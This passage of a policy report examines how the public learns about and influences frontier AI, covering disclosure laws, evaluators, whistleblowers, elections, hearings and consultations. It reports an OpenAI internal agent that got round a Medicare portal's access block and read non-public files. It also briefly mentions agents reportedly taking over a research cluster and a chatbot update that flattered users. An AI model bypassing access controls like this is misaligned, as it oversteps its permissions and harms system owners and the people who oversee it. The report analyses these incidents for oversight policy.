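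Companies with systemic-risk models must also test and secure them, and report serious incidents without undue delay. If the paperwork is not enough to judge whether a company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request the source code. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But confidentiality rules protect most of what officials learn, and the Act gives them less power over a model that a company only uses in-house.

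| Law | What the public sees | What mainly officials see | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks; summaries of risk assessments at release | Risks from internal use; individual incidents; employees' reports | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Summaries of training data; a list of systemic-risk models | Technical documentation; incident reports; most results of inspections | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

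There is no federal equivalent. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, members of Congress have introduced a bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour by their models, but as of October no American system generally required such reports.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and read non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

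The direct harm was small. The agent obtained health statistics and internal file names from the portal, which researchers use for aggregate figures, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

The public did not hear about the Medicare breach involving OpenAI for more than three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

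| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

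Press reports, including TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), usually give the gap between the breach and OpenAI's notice as 84 days. That count runs from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI had known about the breach for about a month when it wrote to the government. It sent the email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, where nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. The agency then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI, with good reason, for taking "way too long", but his own government was responsible for the last two weeks of the delay. The government had also failed to notice the intrusion in June.

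### Would a duty to disclose have helped?

None of the disclosure laws described above would clearly have shortened the delay. SB 53 was in force throughout, but the breach almost certainly did not count as a critical safety incident. That term covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agent got round a government website's restrictions and injured nobody. Even if the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report it, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia, and the report would have gone to an office in California. SB 53 lets that office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

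New York's 72-hour reporting limit had not yet taken effect. A similar limit in Australia, running from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to write by 15 August, cutting the gap from 83 days to 57. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure, but those reports go to Brussels. Australia's data-breach scheme covers personal information, and the agent seems to have found none.

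OpenAI did not know what had happened for most of the 83 days, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that delay. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Such a deadline may even lengthen the delay, because a company that searches less carefully will find less that it has to report. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run, so that failing to look is itself a violation.

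On 10 November the Australian government said it would create a regulator able to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that do not report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted the 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. One is to consider compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's makers did not intend. A rule worded that way would cover the Medicare breach because it would apply even if nobody was hurt. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, says that the announcement included no draft bill, start date or thresholds for which companies it would cover.

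OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that they would welcome a legal duty to tell the authorities, but conceded that doing so was currently voluntary. A legal duty does not guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia was already required to report serious leaks of personal data to the country's privacy regulator, yet an audit found that it reported 117 of 165 such breaches 50 or more days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI, which had no clear duty to report, took about 29 days. The cases differ because it takes time to work out whose personal data has leaked, but a reporting deadline still needs someone to enforce it.

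### Outside evaluators with inside access

Inspection could avoid some of these problems, because an inspector does not have to wait for the company to report. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems, who could follow a training run as it happens and read the company's incident records. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

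OpenAI has gone at least part of the way towards embedding outside evaluators. In November it gave METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations much more access than a few days with a nearly finished model. Whether they count as embedded evaluators depends on how long the access lasts and whether they can choose what to examine. The pledges are voluntary. A large developer would be more firmly bound under SB 53 if it wrote the arrangement into its safety framework, although it could still revise the framework if it published its reasons.

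Who pays for an evaluation affects how far the public can trust the results. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer, which is a familiar problem with company auditors. METR has tried to avoid this by declining payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A public body could instead collect a levy from developers and choose the evaluators itself. Even then, a developer that controlled access could obstruct an evaluator it disliked, so the evaluator would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

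The evaluator's independence also matters less if the developer sets the standard. An outsider with full access could have checked OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6.1 Astra, but would have had no say over the company's threshold. A regulator could set minimum thresholds for the most dangerous abilities and leave evaluators to measure those abilities. It would have to revise the thresholds often, since testers keep finding abilities that nobody had thought to measure.

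Whether the public learns anything from an evaluation depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish. A developer can fairly ask to remove details that would help a thief or a rival, but if it can also remove conclusions, the evaluator effectively works for the developer. If an embedded evaluator had read OpenAI's note on the Medicare breach on 12 August and had the right to alert the affected government, the evaluator could have warned it four weeks sooner. An ordinary confidentiality agreement might have forbidden that warning.

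### Protection for employees

Employees usually know about a problem before any evaluator does, but those who speak up risk their jobs. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Judges can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

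Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must send an employee who raises a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the concerns every quarter with directors and officers, except those the employee has accused.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 are strong but narrow. They cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem in another team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. They apply to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to reports made to journalists or foreign governments. An OpenAI employee who had told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in August would probably have had no protection under SB 53, because a foreign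 government is not a covered recipient and the danger fell far short of catastrophic.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. This makes the public more likely to hear about a danger, but it also leads to more leaks, some of them mistaken.

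Congress might also protect whistleblowers and require incidents to be reported to it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, wrote after the November midterm elections that there were signs of large majorities in both chambers for these two measures, though he was less sure of this than of support for others. He also lists things AI companies have not told the public, such as which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Lawmakers could find out about the models and computing power by asking. They would probably need insiders to tell them about unpublished tests, since an outsider cannot request the results of a test without knowing that it took place.

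### Reports from users

People outside a company also know things that its staff do not. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had missed the problem in its own testing and withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for a permanent system that collects such complaints.

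The proposal has three parts. People affected by an AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns, because hundreds of similar bad experiences might show that a system is faulty even though a single one does not. The administrator acts when a pattern meets a given condition. American health agencies do something similar with vaccines. They compare how often people report a side effect with how often it would normally occur, and investigate if it is reported more often than expected, as happened with heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination.

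Social media already does some of this, but Dai and colleagues point out that it favours problems that make entertaining posts. The flattering chatbot was funny and affected nearly everyone, whereas a medical note-taking tool that gets the timing of doses wrong harms fewer people and will not go viral. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, which makes it hard to spot a pattern in any one of them. The researchers know of no public system of the kind they propose that is in mainstream use for AI.

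What the public learns from a system for reporting problems with AI depends largely on who runs it. If OpenAI collects the reports about ChatGPT, it can fix faults quickly, but the public sees only what the company chooses to share. A government agency or a charity could publish the patterns in the reports, but it would need OpenAI's help to learn how many people use ChatGPT. Without that number, nobody can tell whether 500 complaints is a lot. Organised groups could also flood the system with false reports, so the administrator should treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

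User reports also arrive only after release. The Medicare agent was internal and had no customers, and the agency whose portal it entered did not notice it. To learn about internal use, the public has to rely on official reports, inspectors and employees.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have two good reasons to withhold information. Publishing details of a security weakness helps criminals exploit it, and publishing details of how a company built a model lets rivals, including foreign ones, benefit from its investment. The California Legislature accepted both reasons in SB 53, which lets developers redact the documents they publish under it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

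Security concerns often justify delaying disclosure rather than keeping information secret permanently. OpenAI was right to describe the weakness in the Medicare portal to Services Australia privately, because anyone who read a public description could have tried to exploit it. But the company could have told the public much earlier that an agent had entered a government system without permission, while withholding the system's name and the method. Once engineers have repaired or replaced the portal, there is little reason to keep the method secret.

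Trade secrecy justifies withholding less than companies sometimes imply. A rival could learn a good deal from a developer's training methods, but very little from how often its model exceeds instructions in tests. That figure may embarrass the company and drive away customers, which is a reason for the public to have it. SB 53 requires developers to describe each redaction, so readers at least learn that something is missing. Residents often don't learn even that when local officials sign confidentiality agreements with data-centre firms.

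Governments keep secrets for similar reasons, and sometimes for their own convenience. Australia published the recommendations of its Medicare review but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. American officials were also secretive about the federal testing framework and the FTC's investigation of AI companies. The Australian public learned who knew what, and when, because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released them. In California, the exemption from the public records law would prevent an ordinary citizen from obtaining the equivalent reports.

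A serious argument for that exemption is that people report more candidly when the report will not be used against them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and those who do so promptly are often spared a penalty for unintentional violations. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that AI companies in Australia are also likely to get some protection from penalties if they report promptly. That seems fair for near misses and honest errors, provided it does not protect a company that knew of a danger and carried on.

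Incident reports are harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots file reports, so removing a name usually hides the person. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account detailed enough to be useful may identify the developer even without naming it. California's Office of Emergency Services will face this problem when it writes its first annual summary, which under SB 53 must not include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

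## Elections, legislative hearings and government consultations

Knowing what a developer has done is of little use to people who cannot act on it. Most established ways to act involve government. People can vote officials out, give evidence at a hearing or inquiry, or respond to a government consultation on policy. These routes differ greatly in what they can force anyone to do.

| Route | What it can compel | What it leaves open |
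|---|---|---|
| Election | A change of officeholders | What the winners do about AI |
| Legislative hearing or royal commission | Testimony under oath and documents, if the body uses its legal powers | Whether anyone acts on the evidence |
| Comments on a binding US regulation | A reasoned reply to significant comments, which a court can enforce | What the agency decides |
| Comments on a strategy or report | Usually nothing | Whether the comments change anything |

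### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and advocates of AI regulation soon claimed the result as a mandate. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

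The two networks' figures are not independent, because both come from the same survey. According to Wikipedia's article *2026 United States elections*, NBC, CBS, ABC, CNN, Fox News and the Associated Press all relied on a single poll by the firm SSRS. The two networks also describe the topic differently, one as "AI and data centers" and the other as "AI data centers". A voter angry only about electricity bills could have said yes to either.

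Sampling error hardly matters here, because the pollsters reached about 80,000 voters, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and the margin of error was 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). The form of the question matters much more, because voters could call more than one issue a major factor. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), so 56 per cent looks modest by comparison. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

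The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, of the firm Cygnal, got a far lower figure, saying that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet his respondents put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. The two sets of answers are compatible if AI mattered somewhat to a majority of voters but came first for almost none. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against Republicans. That is possible, but none of these polls shows where AI ranked.

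Whether AI changed any votes is harder to establish. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 per cent to 25. Part of that gap arises because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but the researchers still found a link between opposition and candidate preference after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics.

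That makes some effect plausible. But the survey measured intentions more than two months before the election, and people who disliked President Trump for other reasons may have turned against an industry he championed. In the exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, which also counts against a large effect. CBS News (2026) concluded that the election was a referendum on Trump and that the cost of living weighed heavily on the groups that swung towards Democrats.

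Polls from campaign groups need even more caution. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll, publicised by the group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The figure may well be accurate, but a campaign group can choose which findings to publicise.

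Politicians may respond to an issue even if it decided few votes. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, who lost in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, who won in Pennsylvania, had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted in the article, took this as a sign of public resistance, although he had not seen either governor's internal polling.

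The industry also tries to influence candidates. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in 2025. Its affiliates supported candidates from both parties, so voters could not always punish the industry by switching parties.

Even a politician who wanted to follow voters' wishes would have learned little about frontier models from the result. Voters restricted or rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, but they were voting on buildings and land. Mamo heard people complain that the world was "less and less in their control", but a senator could not work out from that whether to limit training runs, protect jobs or lower electricity bills.

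### Why a mandate may not become a law

A bill on AI normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Overriding his veto would take two thirds of each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. If they all voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

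Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override a veto at the current level of concern, unless supporters weaken the rules until they do little good. The new Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029, and Trump's term ends a few weeks later, so he could veto almost any bill it passes. Two years is a long time in the AI industry, where OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

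Voters also elected Trump, so the veto does not simply thwart the public. The American constitution deliberately makes laws hard to pass without broad agreement. But voters elected him in 2024, before the Hugging Face break-in, and he cannot run again, so they can now punish only his party for his decisions on AI.

Congress can get round the veto in a few limited ways. It can attach AI provisions to bills that a president finds hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund the federal office that he expects to regulate AI. Senators can also refuse to confirm nominees whose views on AI they oppose. State bills need only a governor's signature, not the president's, and California and New York already have laws for frontier developers. The new governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia could sign similar bills if their legislatures passed them.

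### Closed forums and open hearings

The midterms will affect AI companies most immediately through congressional committees, which Democrats will chair in both houses from January. Without the president's approval, these committees can summon witnesses and documents and question people under oath, and a witness who knowingly lies commits a crime. Wiblin wants them to ask OpenAI for a full account of an incident in which he says a swarm of AI agents took over one of its research clusters. He also wants them to ask Anthropic for its evidence that it is safe to give AI systems more and more of the work of building their successors. A committee can force a company to answer such questions, but it cannot order the company to stop a training run.

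The Senate's best-known attempt to learn about AI was a series of nine meetings called the AI Insight Forums, organised in 2023 by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Senators heard from technology executives and other experts in sessions closed to the public and the press. Hickok and Rotenberg, who work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had written to Schumer that June asking him to hold public hearings and release the briefing materials. They object that executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could check the executives' claims, and that the Senate has never released a comprehensive record. The resulting report emphasised new funding, included little about safeguards and mentioned data centres once.

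There is a reasonable case for confidential briefings. Security flaws and trade secrets sometimes have to be kept out of public hearings, as they are from published documents, and the intelligence committees do much of their work in closed session for security reasons. Some senators prefer to make speeches when a hearing is televised, but in private they can admit that they do not understand something.

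These reasons support closing part of an inquiry. Schumer's forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections and copyright as well as national security, and most of these subjects needed no secrecy. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though it dealt with terrorism. A committee on AI could likewise question executives in public, hear classified details in a closed session, and later publish a redacted account of that session.

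Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the closed meetings contributed to the failure of AI legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. This claim is much harder to show. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Congress's open hearings on AI in the same period did not produce a law on frontier models either.

Open hearings leave a record that people can use later. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but voters and journalists could see that he had. If he had made the first statement only at a closed forum, they would have had to rely on leaks to learn of it.

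### Inquiries far from the developers

Legislators can hold hearings on AI training even if they have no authority over it. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said on record that there is a gap in the law on reporting breaches and that they are willing to see it closed. This makes it awkward for either company to oppose a later bill on the subject.

Five weeks after the hearing, the government announced plans for an AI regulator. The hearing may have helped, but nobody can say how much, because the government was also responding to its own review of the breach and to months of bad publicity. An Australian committee can summon a company's local staff, but it would struggle to enforce a summons against an executive in San Francisco who knew when OpenAI first noticed the breach.

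On 5 October, the New York City Council took evidence on AI risk from current and recent former employees of AI companies, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The council cannot regulate a training run in another state, but it can decide how the city uses AI and give insiders a public platform that they may lack elsewhere. Current employees take a risk by testifying. California's SB 53 probably would not protect a developer's employee who did so, because it does not list city councils among the recipients of protected disclosures.

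South Australia has set up a royal commission on AI, which the state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced in August 2026. In Australia, a royal commission is a government-appointed inquiry with legal powers to summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence under oath. It works independently, but the government writes its terms of reference and can ignore its recommendations. Information Age reports that South Australia's commission will cost up to A$3 million and deliver its final report by July 2027.

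The commissioners will study how AI could raise productivity and transform the state's economy, how schools should adapt, and how the public service should use the technology. They will also consider how to protect people from AI's risks. The government has said that it will not delay any state rules on AI while they work. This avoids the common problem of ministers using long inquiries as a reason to wait, but it also means some decisions may be final before the commission reports.

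The terms of reference for South Australia's commission exclude AI infrastructure such as data centres. This is a strange omission, because the state government controls planning permission within its borders but has almost no influence over how OpenAI trains a model in the United States. The commission can advise on how South Australians should adapt to AI, but not on data centres, the one part of building AI that their government could refuse.

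The choice of commissioners also matters. The chair, Iain Ross, is an economist and former judge who led the national workplace tribunal for more than a decade, so he knows a good deal about workers' interests. Kate Pounder ran the technology industry's main representative body until early 2025. Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, is a general partner at the investment firm AIX Ventures. The state has also signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore attracting investment and developing AI skills. None of this shows that the commission will favour the industry, and an inquiry without technical expertise would be worse. But most of the public will take part only if the commission calls for submissions or summons them, and they have no say over its agenda.

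### What three governments did with public comments

Governments often invite written comments on AI policy. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations in *Lost in Translation*. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about models whose trained parameters anyone can download, Colombia's science ministry about a national roadmap for ethical AI, and Australia's industry department about safe and responsible AI. The researchers listed everyone whose comments were available, grouped them by how they described themselves, and examined how each government publicised its consultation, what it gave people to read and what it did with the replies.

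| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published submissions |
| What followed | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | A final roadmap six days after closing | A published response, and a temporary expert group |

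Only about one person in a million responded in the United States, and about one in 50,000 in Australia. A consultation can still be useful with so few responses, since officials are looking for arguments and evidence, and a single good comment can expose a flaw in a policy. The bigger problem is that most respondents were insiders, the researchers found, and insiders usually have other ways to reach officials. In Colombia, only one of the 73 respondents replied purely as an individual.

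The way officials ran the consultations made this more likely. The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened, did not attach it to the announcement, and first mentioned the consultation on social media five days before it closed. One respondent complained that the document was hard to find.

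Australia's consultation drew a considerably larger response. Officials asked for written submissions and held an online town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables with 204 participants in all. The consultation coincided with the findings of a royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The researchers suggest this may have made Australians more willing to comment. If so, the department's efforts explain only part of the larger response.

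Officials' record on adopting public comments is mostly poor. Alan Davidson, who ran the NTIA, said that it had "listened to concerns", but did not say which. The Colombian ministry told the researchers that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The Australian government published what it had heard and how it would respond, which included setting up an expert group to advise on AI safeguards. That group worked until September 2024.

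Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia, which gave reasons and acted on a request from commenters, though the temporary committee it set up is a small concession. The study also cannot show what would have happened without the comments. The researchers chose countries that publish the comments they receive, so governments that keep comments private may do worse.

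None of the three exercises carried a legal obligation to respond to significant comments. The Administrative Procedure Act requires American agencies to invite comments when they make binding regulations, and a court can strike down a regulation if the agency ignores a significant comment. The NTIA was writing a report, so it had no such obligation. Federal policy on frontier models consists largely of voluntary agreements and an executive order, so this protection often does not apply.

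Winning a change in a policy document may not be enough either. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a study of 135 countries, found evidence that governments were carrying out their AI frameworks in only 55 per cent of the cases where one was active. In a survey cited by Aaronson and Moreno, 32 per cent of people across the wealthy countries of the OECD thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. The evidence from these three countries justifies that scepticism.

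### How the EU drafted its code and standards

The European Union gave outsiders a larger part in writing detailed rules, through a code of practice that explains how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it is meeting those duties. People who helped to write the code therefore influenced requirements that the Commission can enforce with fines.

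The European Commission's AI Office began work on the code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2024 with a public consultation, which drew about 430 submissions. It then appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and draft the code. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and released the final version in July 2025, two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the EU's AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

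The process did well at answering participants, because they could compare each draft with the previous one. It is much more doubtful that everyone had a similar chance of influencing the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, campaign groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers got separate workshops with the experts. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for questions they wanted answered.

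The second draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, but the third moved it to a list of risks that companies should merely consider. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament protested. The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over them.

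The AI Office had a good reason to talk to developers separately, because developers know which tests are feasible and would have to carry out whatever the code required. The final text also contains duties that they disliked, as Meta's refusal shows. But complaints from both sides do not make the process fair. The drafts show what changed but not whose arguments led to the changes, and meeting the drafters gave a developer more influence than voting for a question gave a campaigner. The Commission could have addressed much of the complaint by publishing minutes of the workshops and holding equivalent workshops for other groups.

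Industry has a stronger position in setting technical standards. The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, mainly for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. National standards bodies nominate the experts and cast the votes. Recognised groups for consumers and workers can attend and comment but not vote.

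Taking part requires years of unpaid technical work, which a large company can afford far more easily than a charity. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the main AI committee came from companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent from civil society. The committee must decide how to measure errors and how much risk to a person's rights is acceptable, but few of the people affected by the decision about risk take part in making it.

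### Using AI to read public comments

If many more people commented, officials would struggle to read what they wrote. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change a single limit on air pollution, received 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses this case to argue that American agencies need expertise to govern complex technologies, but that the more complex their work becomes, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to supervise them. The usual remedy is more procedure, which eventually makes the government itself harder to understand.

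Caputo, a lawyer, thinks AI could ease the problem for both sides. An agency could use it to sort and summarise comments, and a court or a member of the public could use it to find the assumptions in a long technical record and check whether the agency had dealt with an objection. He would require agencies to document the purpose and testing of each AI system they use, and to keep monitoring it. He accepts that agencies would first have to test such systems in each field.

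A summary can also omit the most useful comment. Suppose 50,000 people write that they fear AI, and one engineer points out that a proposed test would miss a particular kind of attack. Software that looks for common themes will report the fear but may leave out the engineer's point. Officials could reduce this risk by having the system flag unusual claims for a person to read, and by publishing the original comments so the engineer can see whether anyone noticed the point.

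Fake comments are an older problem that AI makes worse. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet regulation in 2017 were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student. Most relied on copied text or invented names, which investigators could detect, but language models can write a different comment each time. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019) describes how Max Weiss sent 1,001 computer-written comments about an Idaho health programme to a government website. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people trying to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss used a model far weaker than today's, and withdrew the comments afterwards.

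Such a flood could benefit a company that wants to delay a rule, even if it persuades nobody. In principle the number of comments should not matter, because agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, but an agency that must answer every significant comment can lose months to thousands of plausible ones. Checking identities would help, but it would disadvantage people with reason to hide theirs. A third of the individuals who responded to the NTIA were anonymous, and some may have worked for the companies under discussion.

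### AI agents as representatives

Another proposal is to let AI systems speak for people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each interview one person about a policy and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate AI system drafts the policy and revises it after each round. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest that such agents could join far more discussions than a person has time for. Agents could also consider private information that a company or government cannot easily share.

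The researchers began with simulated people. In the first 1,000 discussions, about how to govern swarms of AI agents, everyone agreed at the earliest opportunity because almost any well-worded statement satisfied them. The researchers then switched to a task that forces disagreement, dividing a budget among four priorities. They measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched what that person had wanted. For example, if someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the match would be 90 out of 100.

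Across 5,947 of these discussions, some agents had more influence for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case. Agents did better if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also did better if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the other four models. In a real process, people who knew how to instruct their agents, or could pay for a better one, would have an advantage. An organiser could limit this by giving everyone the same model and fixing the length of messages, but the organiser's choices would then affect the outcome.

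The researchers then recruited 746 real people, who each tried three ways of dividing such a budget. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four agents playing other people. In another, an agent represented them, and in the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Participants preferred having an agent to the single system, but most preferred to take part themselves. Compared with the single system, having an agent produced 68 per cent of the gain in satisfaction that came from taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gain in perceived fairness.

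These results show that people found the process acceptable, but not that it represents the public. Each person deliberated only with AI, which played all the other participants. The budgets were imaginary, so no official or company had to act on them. People rated how fair the process felt, but a process can feel fair to someone whose agent has, without their knowledge, conceded the point that mattered most to them.

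A developer could, in theory, let thousands of agents representing people examine confidential test results before it restarted a training run, and get an answer within hours. This use would matter most for frontier AI because it would address both the industry's speed and its secrecy, but it is also the hardest to check. The people represented could not see the evidence or judge how well their agents had argued, and the developer might have built the agents itself. Anthis and colleagues recommend using them cautiously, to amplify what people say rather than to replace them.

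## Citizens' assemblies and proposals to let them set the pace of AI development

A citizens' assembly is a small group of people, chosen by lot to mirror a population, who study an issue on everyone else's behalf. They spend days hearing evidence and deliberating, and make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to city planning. In 2026 several writers proposed using assemblies to govern frontier AI, and two suggested that a global assembly could set the pace of its development.

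### How an assembly works

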